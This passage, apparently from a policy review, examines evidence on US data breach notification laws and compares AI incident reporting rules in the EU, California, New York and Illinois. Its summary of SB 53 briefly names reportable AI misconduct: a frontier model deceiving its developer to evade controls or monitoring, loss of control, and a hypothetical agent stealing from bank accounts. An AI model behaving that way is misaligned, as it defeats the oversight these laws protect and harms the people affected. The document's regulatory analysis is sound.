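An earlier version, *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2024), divided companies by how closely their business resembled that of firms with AI patents. Again one group gained and the other lost. The gains were largest among companies in the states that adopted notification laws first, beginning with California. California's technology companies grew quickly after 2003 for many reasons, including the recovery from the dot-com crash, and it's hard to believe that its notification law was a major one. The two versions also differ on security patents, where a notification law should have its most direct effect. The earlier one found no significant increase except at long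 horizons, while the later one found up to five more a year in the group that gained.

Both papers use Amazon's 1-Click ordering as an example of security work that led to a product, but Amazon patented 1-Click in 1999, before any state had a notification law. The mechanism is possible, and the method avoids comparisons with earlier adopters, but these estimates should carry little weight in judging the laws.

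### Shareholder risk and withheld bad news

Shareholders seem to have seen benefits in notification laws as well as costs. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) found that the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, fell on average after states passed the laws. Share prices also rose on key dates in the laws' passage.

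Ashraf and Sunder argue that the laws pushed managers to reduce risks they had been neglecting, even though companies could have improved their security without a law. The cost of equity fell less at companies that had already acted on cyber risk, as one would expect if better security caused the fall. Companies also became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment and to have a cybersecurity officer, which fits the changes in executives that Kim, Wang and Wu found.

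Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, also used staggered adoption and estimated that the laws increased the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price. They attribute this to managers holding back bad news because they fear investors will overreact to a breach they must disclose. The withheld news can then build up and come out all at once.

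The two findings are compatible, since a share can become safer in most years and still be more likely to crash. The cause of the crashes is less certain. An average breach announcement moves the share price by well under 1 percent, so ordinary notices can't be causing the crashes directly. But the disclosure of a few very damaging breaches that would otherwise have stayed secret could cause them, and in that case the law would be working as intended.

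Ashraf and Sunder's result partly addresses this concern, because investors seem to have expected the laws to do more good than harm. But investors who bid up shares when a law passed could not have known how much bad news managers would later withhold.

Ashraf and Sunder's findings are also harder to reconcile with the evidence that the laws raised borrowing costs. Shareholders gain if better security makes a company more profitable, while a lender gets the same interest however well the company does, and so may care more about a rare but ruinous lawsuit. That might explain the difference, but so might the choice of companies. All of the studies that use the state laws also rely on a company's home state, which is a poor guide to the laws it faces.

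### Why lenders can react when customers don't

Hydari and colleagues say that notification laws are meant to change companies' behaviour primarily through lost sales, and argue that the laws may be ineffective without them. But a breach can be expensive even if every customer stays, because the company still has to pay for investigators, letters, lawyers and settlements. When Home Depot warned investors about the 2014 breach, it listed liabilities, litigation and remediation, but did not mention losing customers.

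These costs are small for each customer but large for the company. If a breach of 56 million cards costs a retailer $5 per card, the retailer loses $280 million, and its bank will want to know that before renewing a loan. The bank also has staff who assess such risks, and *Cybersecurity Risk and Bank Loan Contracting* (Sheneman, 2025) starts from the theory that lenders have private information about borrowers, which ordinary customers lack. No shopper would change stores over $5. Shoppers also can't see how well a store protects its registers and, after reading about breaches at both Target and Home Depot, may doubt that any rival is safer.

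The argument depends on lawsuits and regulators continuing to impose costs. Hydari and colleagues doubt that lawsuits do, because US courts often dismiss data breach cases when plaintiffs can't show a concrete injury. But Boasiako and Keefe cite an earlier study in which about half of the federal breach lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2011 were settled. If courts have become stricter since then, lenders should have less to fear from disclosure than the older loan data suggest.

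### How much security the market penalty would buy

A rough calculation shows what these reactions are worth as a deterrent. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and could cut that to 1 percent by spending more on security. This would prevent one breach every hundred years on average, so the company should spend at most one hundredth of the cost of a breach on the extra security each year.

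| Estimated cost of a disclosed breach | Based on | Most a company should spend per year to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $17 million in extra interest | Huang and Wang, higher spread for a full loan | $170,000 |
| $27 million in market value | 0.27 percent of $10 billion | $270,000 |
| $60 million in market value | 0.6 percent of $10 billion | $600,000 |
| $85 million in market value | Schuetz and Foerderer, with strategic timing | $850,000 |
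| $347 million in market value | Schuetz and Foerderer, without it | $3.5 million |

The rows can't be added together, because a share price should already reflect higher interest and any lost sales. The 2 percent is invented, and a company that holds a lot of valuable data may face a much higher risk. Some of the cost would arise without disclosure, so the law adds less than the table shows.

For a company worth $10 billion, a few hundred thousand dollars a year pays for perhaps one or two more security engineers. That is consistent with the modest changes in security practice that researchers have found. Managers may respond more strongly than the company's finances justify, since they can lose their jobs over a breach. The same penalties also give a company more reason to conceal a breach. Lenders offset this slightly. Huang and Wang found that spreads rose less at breached companies that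 did more to fix the problem, for example by hiring outside experts or compensating customers.

Customers, investors and lenders put little pressure on the hospitals, schools and government offices where more than half of recorded breaches happen, so deterrence there has to come almost entirely from regulators, lawsuits and embarrassment.

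## Surveys, notice letters and estimates of unreported breaches

Few customers leave a company after a breach, but customers can still protect themselves, and helping them do so was the main purpose of California's law. Complaint counts don't measure whether they do, so researchers have asked people how they reacted to a notice and read the letters that firms sent. They have also tried to estimate how many breaches never became public.

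### What people remember doing

In 2015 RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 2,038 adults from a nationally representative panel. Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016), in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, found that 43 percent remembered ever receiving a breach notice and 26 percent remembered one from the past year. People who had ever received one then answered questions about the most recent:

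- 51 percent changed a password or PIN
- 22 percent did nothing
- 60 percent remembered an offer of credit monitoring or similar help, and 62 percent of those accepted it
- 11 percent stopped dealing with the company, and another 23 percent gave it less business

More than three quarters of respondents took some action, but many may have taken the wrong precaution. Only 13 percent said the breach had exposed account details such as a username or password, so most of those who changed a password or PIN did so after a breach that, as far as they knew, had exposed other information. A new password doesn't stop a thief with a Social Security number from opening an account. A credit freeze can, but the questionnaire didn't list freezes as an action, so the survey doesn't measure how many people placed one.

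Some recipients had little to go on. 18 percent said that the company never told them what kind of data it had lost.

The 62 percent who accepted help is surprisingly high. An official at Experian, which sells such protection, said the usual figure was often less than 10 percent, and take-up after the ChoicePoint breach was also below 10 percent. Part of the gap arises because the 62 percent counts only people who were offered help. Among everyone who remembered a notice, only about 37 percent got an offer and accepted it. Memory probably explains some of the rest, since people who threw a letter away unread are unlikely to recall it in a survey. Respondents had therefore probably paid more attention than the average recipient, which would also inflate the share who took precautions.

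People may also exaggerate how much they punish companies. A third of those notified said they had reduced or stopped their business with the firm. Hydari and colleagues found no sign of such a shift in Home Depot's sales, but their estimate was imprecise.

Of the survey respondents who remembered a notice, 44 percent already knew about the breach, mostly from the media or from a bank or other third party. The letter may have told them little new, but the law may still have helped them find out, because journalists often learn of breaches from notices that the law requires.

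### Breaches that people never heard about

Researchers can reduce the memory problem by starting from breaches known to have exposed the person surveyed. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, looked up participants' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of leaked accounts, and asked each participant about up to three breaches. Of 413 participants, 73 percent had an address in at least one breach, and these participants had been unaware of 74 percent of the breaches the researchers showed them.

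The figure suggests that people know about only a small part of their data's exposure. It isn't a failure rate for notification laws, because many entries in such a database involve email addresses and passwords, which some state laws have not covered, and a participant may have received a notice and forgotten it.

Participants who already knew about a breach, or were more worried about it, were more likely to act or intend to act. *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, by Mayer, Zou and colleagues, adds a second survey to the original results, which 108 of the participants answered about six months later. Many had not done what they had planned. Some had forgotten, some thought the effort outweighed the benefit, and others were apathetic or resigned to breaches. The gap between intention and action may be larger among the roughly three quarters who didn't answer the second survey, since they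 were presumably less interested in the subject.

### Doing nothing after the Equifax breach

In *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 people about the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, four or five months after the company disclosed it. Twenty knew of a breach at one of the big credit bureaus, and 19 named identity theft as a risk, but 14 had taken no protective action.

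Four people had placed a credit freeze with at least one bureau, but only one had paid for freezes at all three big bureaus after the breach. A freeze then typically cost $5 to $10 per bureau, and lifting it usually cost money too. Freezes have been free since 2018, so cost is no longer an obstacle.

The other reasons had less to do with money. Half of the interviewees thought a credit freeze meant freezing a credit card, and only three could correctly describe a fraud alert, which asks lenders to check an applicant's identity more carefully. Some expected thieves to go after richer people. Six had noticed nothing wrong since the breach and took that to mean they didn't need to act. Advice from a trusted person seemed to work better than news reports, and all four people who got it followed it.

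A sample of 24 people is too small to show how common each reason is, and this one was better educated than the population. But records from TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, also suggest that few people acted. Zou and colleagues cite a survey by the monitoring site Credit Sesame, which found that only 0.44 percent of TransUnion's credit reports had a freeze ten days after the announcement.

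Doing nothing may have been reasonable for some people. Thieves can't use 147 million records at once, so the risk to any one person may be too small to justify much effort. Mayer and colleagues call for research into when inaction is rational. If inaction is often rational, clearer letters would change behaviour less than their supporters hope.

The interviews are also imperfect evidence about notice letters, because Equifax set up a website where people had to check for themselves whether the breach affected them. One interviewee expected Equifax to contact her if she was affected, and assumed she was fine when it didn't. An overlooked drawback of late notices and harm exceptions is that people who expect a warning may read its absence as a sign of safety.

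### What the letters contain

Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, analysed 445 breach notice letters that firms sent in 2014. The letters came from the websites of the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, the only four who published them that year.

Only 166 letters gave both the date of the breach and the date the firm discovered it, and 70 gave neither. Recipients need the breach date to tell how long a thief may have had their data, and anyone outside the firm needs the discovery date to tell how long the firm waited to send the letters. At the time, only four states required letters to include the date of the breach.

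The dates that firms did provide show where the time goes.

| Cause of the breach | Average days from breach to discovery | Average days from discovery to letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or malware | 158 | 39 |
| Dishonest insider | 250 | 45 |
| Lost or stolen papers or devices | 18 | 39 |
| Accidental disclosure | 78 | 33 |
| All causes | 113 | 38 |

Most of the delay came before the firm knew of the breach. If every firm had notified customers on the day it discovered a hack, thieves would still have had a head start of about five months on average. A deadline for sending letters can therefore help much more after a lost laptop than after a hack. The averages overstate the typical delay, since half of the letters that gave a breach date went out within 58 days of the breach, which may be soon enough for many precautions to help.

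About 47 percent of the 2014 letters that gave a discovery date went out within 30 days of it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calculated only 10 percent for California in 2020–2025, and the large gap supports the suspicion that its figure measures time from the breach rather than from its discovery. However, the two figures cover different years and states, and the true share in 2014 was probably below 47 percent because slow firms have a reason to leave out the dates.

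Bisogni also coded the wording of the letters. About 30 percent were reassuring, with phrases such as "we have no reason to believe" that anyone had misused the data, 60 percent were neutral, and 10 percent conveyed alarm. About half encouraged the reader to take specific steps, while the rest only listed options. None gave the number of people affected, although firms often included it in their letters to the attorney general.

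Bisogni concludes that 23 percent of the letters played down the breach. This figure warrants caution because it combines 74 "no worries" letters with 29 "junk" letters that a reader could mistake for advertising, and the article is inconsistent about which type had a reassuring tone. The simpler figure of 30 percent is easier to interpret.

Reassurance was most common where the firm was most clearly at fault, appearing in 45 percent of letters about accidental disclosures but only 18 percent of those about hacking. Bisogni suspects that firms were minimising their own mistakes. That may be true, but an email sent to the wrong customer is also usually less dangerous than a break-in by criminals, so many of these firms may have been right to reassure people.

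Even a candid letter may be hard to use. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) studied the readability and usability of notices in *You 'Might' Be Affected*. A 2015 legislative analysis cited by Ablon and colleagues noted that notices were often written at college level. Notices are also often unclear about how serious the risk is and which of the recommended steps matters most, according to Mayer and colleagues. Coding letters for these flaws can't show how much harm the flaws cause. A better test would be to send different versions of a letter to randomly chosen victims of the same breach and compare how many placed a credit freeze.

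### What firms admit to

Bisogni cites a 2013 poll by the security company ThreatTrack in which 57 percent of 200 security professionals at US companies said they had experienced a breach that they didn't disclose. According to an earlier poll of about 300 people at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, more than 89 percent of security incidents in 2007 went unreported.

Neither number measures how often firms break notification laws. Most security incidents don't expose personal data, and a firm may lawfully stay silent about stolen trade secrets or encrypted records. The first poll also counts respondents rather than breaches, so a company that disclosed nine breaches and hid one would count towards the 57 percent.

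Bisogni and colleagues report that Moore, Dynes and Chang found most firms described cybersecurity as a growing priority because of breaches at their own company or elsewhere. Firms hear of many breaches elsewhere only because of disclosure, so this gives some support to the idea that disclosure leads firms to improve security through learning and deterrence. But security managers have a reason to call their own work a priority, and researchers can't use their answers to separate the effect of the laws from that of the breaches.

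Breaches may be harder to conceal than the polls suggest. Ablon and colleagues cite a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which unrelated third parties discovered 70 to 80 percent of breaches. If a bank or the police found the breach first, the firm can keep it secret only if they stay silent too. In that case, the chance of exposure in the earlier model of reporting would be well above 10 percent. However, such figures include only breaches that somebody eventually found.

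### Estimating unreported breaches from differences between laws

Bisogni and colleagues used the differences between state laws to estimate how many breaches the public never hears about. They worked as follows:

1. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 from the database of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, and sorted them by state, year and five sectors.
2. They compared each count with the number of organisations in that state and sector.
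3. They assumed that organisations in the same sector are equally likely to have a breach in every state. Apart from chance and a few control variables, differences in reported breaches must then come from the laws.
4. A regression estimated how much each legal provision raised or lowered the number of reported breaches.
5. They used the result to predict how many breaches would have become public in 2015 if every attorney general had published notices, every state had required notice to credit reporting agencies, and no state had a harm exception.

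The prediction was 1,264 breaches, but only 781 were reported. By that estimate, about 483 breaches, or 38 percent of the predicted total, went unreported that year under the existing laws.

For example, a state might have 20 reported breaches, a harm exception and no duty to inform the attorney general or credit agencies. In the model, publication by the attorney general multiplies the count by 1.43, notice to credit agencies multiplies it by 1.34, and removing the exception divides it by 0.79. Together, these changes raise the predicted count to about 49, which implies that the public now hears of only two in five of those breaches.

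The table shows the effect of each provision, first for all sectors and then without finance, retail and other business. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Provision | Change in reported breaches, all sectors (95 percent interval) | Health care, education and government only |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes notices | +43 percent (+7 to +93) | +28 percent (−7 to +77) |
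| Notice to credit agencies | +34 percent (+11 to +61) | +24 percent (+1 to +53) |
| Harm exception | −21 percent (−35 to −3) | +2 percent (−19 to +28) |
| Individuals can sue | +13 percent (−6 to +35) | +18 percent (−5 to +46) |
| Cap on penalties | −5 percent (−20 to +12) | −7 percent (−23 to +12) |

Nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the first two provisions. In these cases the firms had mostly told their customers, but the breaches never appeared in a public database. Small breaches seem especially likely to go unrecorded this way. Where there was neither a public list nor notice to credit agencies, the typical recorded breach was larger, presumably because with more victims it was more likely that one would contact a journalist.

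The rest comes from harm exceptions, and this part is shaky. The harm exception's effect disappears and doesn't keep its direction when Bisogni and colleagues leave out finance and business. They still call their results robust, on the grounds that the effects keep their direction in this test. They dropped these sectors because they contain most of the companies that operate in several states, which the database lists under their headquarters. The exception's apparent effect could therefore reflect where large companies are based. Another possible explanation is that a state exception matters less to hospitals, which also have to follow federal notification rules. If the effect is real, it is concentrated among retail and other businesses, where the exception cuts reports by about half in another version of the model.

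The assumption of equal risk is also doubtful. The model counts a corner shop and a national retailer as one organisation each, so a state with bigger companies will seem to report more. If Californian firms hold more data than firms elsewhere, the model will attribute their extra breaches to California's public list. The controls for crime, income and the concentration of firms made little difference, but none measures how much data a firm holds.

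Even if the assumption holds, the figure of 1,264 leaves out breaches that firms conceal illegally or never detect. These happen under every state's law, so comparing states can't reveal them. Bisogni and colleagues looked for signs of undetected breaches in the causes that firms gave in their letters. Retail and other businesses reported more hacks than the average pattern across sectors implied, and fewer accidental disclosures (29 rather than 51). That could mean that these businesses overlook their own mistakes, or that hackers target them more.

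A comparison with Europe suggests that the US total may be much higher. The Dutch regulator received 2,300 breach reports in the first three months of 2017, from a country with about a twentieth of the US population. Part of the difference comes from broader European rules, and from firms that report trivial events to a regulator that doesn't publish them. But trivial events seem unlikely to explain all of it.

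Neither caps on penalties nor a right to sue had a clear effect on reporting. Bisogni and colleagues infer that firms worry less about penalties than about the harm to their reputation if a hidden breach comes out. Firms may instead think exposure so unlikely that the size of the penalty hardly matters to them. The intervals are also wide enough to allow a moderate effect.

### Why comparisons between states may miss an effect

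These sources help explain why the statistical studies find so little effect. Ablon and colleagues compared respondents in Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota, which still had no notification law in 2015, with those in other states. In the three states, 43 percent had ever received a notice, compared with 51 percent elsewhere, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Spillover between states would produce a small gap like this.

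If notices reduce identity theft only by prompting recipients to protect themselves, comparing the two groups of states would capture the effect on only 8 people in every 100, even though 51 in every 100 received a notice. If notices cut identity theft by 6 percent where a law was in force, the comparison would show a fall of only about 1 percent. Few respondents lived in the three states, so the true gap in the share of people notified could be larger. It was probably larger in the mid-2000s, when most states passed their laws and fewer companies were used to notifying everyone.

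Breach counts also depend heavily on the choice of database. For 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found 783 breaches in the Identity Theft Resource Center's database but only 330 in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database, which Vaaler and Greenwood used.

The surveys are as compatible with a small hidden benefit from the laws as with a large one, since many people do nothing and many letters come late. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare fraud among similar victims of the same breach who received their letters at different times. ChoicePoint nearly created such an experiment when it warned its Californian victims before the others. Fraud records for both groups could have shown whether the earlier warning reduced fraud, and by how much.

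## What AI incident reporting laws require

Companies send breach notification letters to tell people that their data has been exposed. AI incident reporting laws rarely require a similar notice. A developer whose system has hurt someone must usually report it to a government office, and in most cases the report does not have to be made public.

By July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

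### The EU duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that develop or sell high-risk AI systems, which are those intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as a safety component of a regulated product. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The trigger for Article 73 is a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

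- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "or indirectly" make the definition of a serious incident fairly broad. If a screening tool ranks job applicants by ethnicity and a manager then rejects the lowest-ranked, the provider may have a serious incident to report even though a person made the decision. But the harm must already have happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

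The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. In some cases the period starts when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware, so a provider may need its customers to tell it about incidents quickly.

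A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves evidence a regulator would need to learn from the incident. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must also notify the European Commission of every serious incident.

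No provider has to do any of this yet. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. However, it did not mention the start date of Article 73 itself, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

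Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law this way and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. That seems the only workable reading, though a court could in principle disagree.

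The delay will have effects beyond the new start dates because, under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that sells a CV-screening tool in 2026 and never redesigns it might never have to report an incident under Article 73. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

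Guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to explain the duty by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* invited comments on a draft until 7 November 2025. The final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. It doesn't seem to have been published, since a Latvijas Banka page that takes account of the postponement still lists the guidance as a draft. The draft covers two questions that determine when the deadlines start: how a provider should assess causation and when it counts as aware of an incident.

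The 2026 amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. With some exceptions, such as systems used in policing, providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider's representative is in Ireland and its system harms people in Spain, the new paragraph of the Act does not require the Office to tell the Spanish authority, which would have received the report under the ordinary rule.

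### The EU duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to a guide to the frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, and neither do 31 US breach notification laws.

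The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI fills this gap for companies that sign it. Its Commitment 9 sets deadlines by type of harm, and they closely match those in Article 73.

| What happened | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
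| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The important difference is in the cybersecurity row. A signatory must report a theft of model weights even if it has not yet hurt anybody. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

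After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must set out the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns the company has noticed and what it has done or recommends. The company must keep its records for at least five years. A Commission template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers a little less reluctant to file.

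Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its part on safety and security, and Meta has not. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means, but it has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request information that a company has not volunteered. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, in November 2026 it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where in the EU these had an effect.

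Two parts of the duty's scope are unclear. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a model can behave in unintended ways without causing any of the listed harms, in which case no deadline clearly applies. It also says Article 55 takes effect once a company places a model on the market, which would exclude models used only internally. But Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that some unreleased models may be covered.

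### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents. It defines them as companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. Most of the law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The trigger is a critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

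- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

The second part depends on how the law defines a catastrophic risk. There must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That risk must also come from a model doing one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

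The fourth limb doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke deception, and it covers behaviour only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. But it is the only limb that doesn't require harm, so it comes closest to a duty to report a near miss.

California's threshold is very high compared with other reporting laws. If an AI agent stole $400 million from thousands of bank accounts without physically hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the natural reading is that the developer would not have to report it, because the loss is below $1 billion. In the EU, a signatory of the Code would probably have to report the same event within 15 days as serious harm to property. If a model's weights are stolen, the Code requires a report within five days, while California requires one only once the theft has led to death or injury, or to harm on a catastrophic scale.

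Under the law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a dangerous malfunction that hasn't yet injured anyone may fall outside both deadlines.

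The form for reports has to cover just four things:

- the date
- why the incident qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) does not have to ask developers for the root cause of an incident, and developers may submit what they learn later but don't have to. Without this information, officials will know that something happened but perhaps not how another company could prevent it. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

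Reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or an injured person can't get them through a records request. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may contain very little, because the law covers so few developers and sets such a high threshold. In a year with only one or two incidents, almost any useful detail could reveal which company was involved. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

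A developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but according to METR, this penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but doesn't face the penalty. This gap may be minor for now, since few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford to train at this scale.

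California could stop receiving some reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers could then comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. Congress has not yet passed such a law. By early December 2026, members had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

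### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies and risks as SB 53, and METR describes both as otherwise very similar to it. Both shorten the ordinary reporting deadline from SB 53's 15 days to 72 hours and keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Companies report to the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

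Developers that operate nationwide will probably treat 72 hours as their working deadline in every state. A company that has already written a report for New York gains little by waiting another 12 days to send it to California. National firms had a similar reason to follow the strictest breach notification law.

Illinois also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Audits made firms report in Laube and Böhme's model, but the Illinois audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. The law doesn't direct the auditor to search for concealed incidents, though the auditor might find one when checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

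Employees may be more likely to expose a concealed incident. California protects all employees based in the state from retaliation for reporting to a government agency that their employer broke SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it did. Illinois bars retaliation for good-faith disclosures of any violation of its law, and METR notes that this might cover disclosures to the press.

### Victims and officials

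The table compares these duties with a typical state breach notification law.

| | Typical breach notification law | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The people affected, and a state agency in 36 of 51 jurisdictions | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Cal OES | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general |
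| Trigger | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal data, in some states only if harm is likely | Serious incident that has caused a listed harm | Serious incident, including theft of model weights | Critical safety incident | As in California |
| Deadline | 30 to 60 days in 20 jurisdictions, no fixed number in 31 | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
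| Publicity | A letter to each victim, and a public list in 21 jurisdictions | No notice to victims | No notice to victims | Confidential, with an anonymised annual report from 2027 | No notice to victims |
| Penalty | Varies by state; individuals have an explicit right to sue in 24 jurisdictions | Fines, under national rules or from the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Similar to California |
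| Firms covered | Almost any organisation that holds residents' personal data | Providers in many sectors, but none before December 2027 | A small group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | A handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | As in California |

The firms covered can't be counted exactly, because coverage depends on how much computing power each company used in training, which outsiders often have to estimate. The US group is small. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) judged from such estimates that even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below SB 53's threshold.

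The AI laws set shorter deadlines than breach notification laws, and the EU can impose much larger fines than California. But the most important difference is who must be notified, shown in the first row. Breach notification laws require notice to victims first, whereas the AI laws require reports to officials first and mostly don't require notifying anyone else.

Confidential reports do little to help people take precautions. People injured by an AI system generally know they are hurt, but they may not know that AI was involved or that the same system has hurt others, and they won't learn this from a confidential report. The authority that receives the report could still act on their behalf. In the EU, it can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, which would alert users. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require Cal OES to warn anyone.

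This design has practical advantages. A company that loses a customer database usually has a list of people to notify, but a developer whose model helped a stranger attack a power grid does not. A public account of how the attack worked could also help other attackers. These reasons apply less when an AI system harms a customer the developer can identify.

Confidentiality also means that a smaller penalty can be enough to motivate reporting. Suppose the earlier $20 million incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and filing a confidential report doesn't change that chance. Filing then avoids a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine, which saves $100,000 on average, so it makes financial sense if it costs less than that. With public disclosure, the penalty had to exceed $180 million for reporting to make financial sense.

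The estimate is too optimistic if reporting an incident makes a leak or an investigation more likely. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to report, but it also weakens deterrence because customers, investors and lenders can't react to incidents they never hear about. The remaining benefit is learning from incidents, mainly by the few officials who read the reports. The EU's Code requires root causes and follow-up reports, which give those officials far more to learn from than California's four-item form.

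### Twenty other jurisdictions

Few other governments have gone even this far. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that matter for how AI is used but host no frontier developer. The list includes the EU and, separately, France and Germany. It excludes the US and China.

Eight of the 20 jurisdictions imposed no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the duties that come from EU law, so half of the 20 had none of their own.

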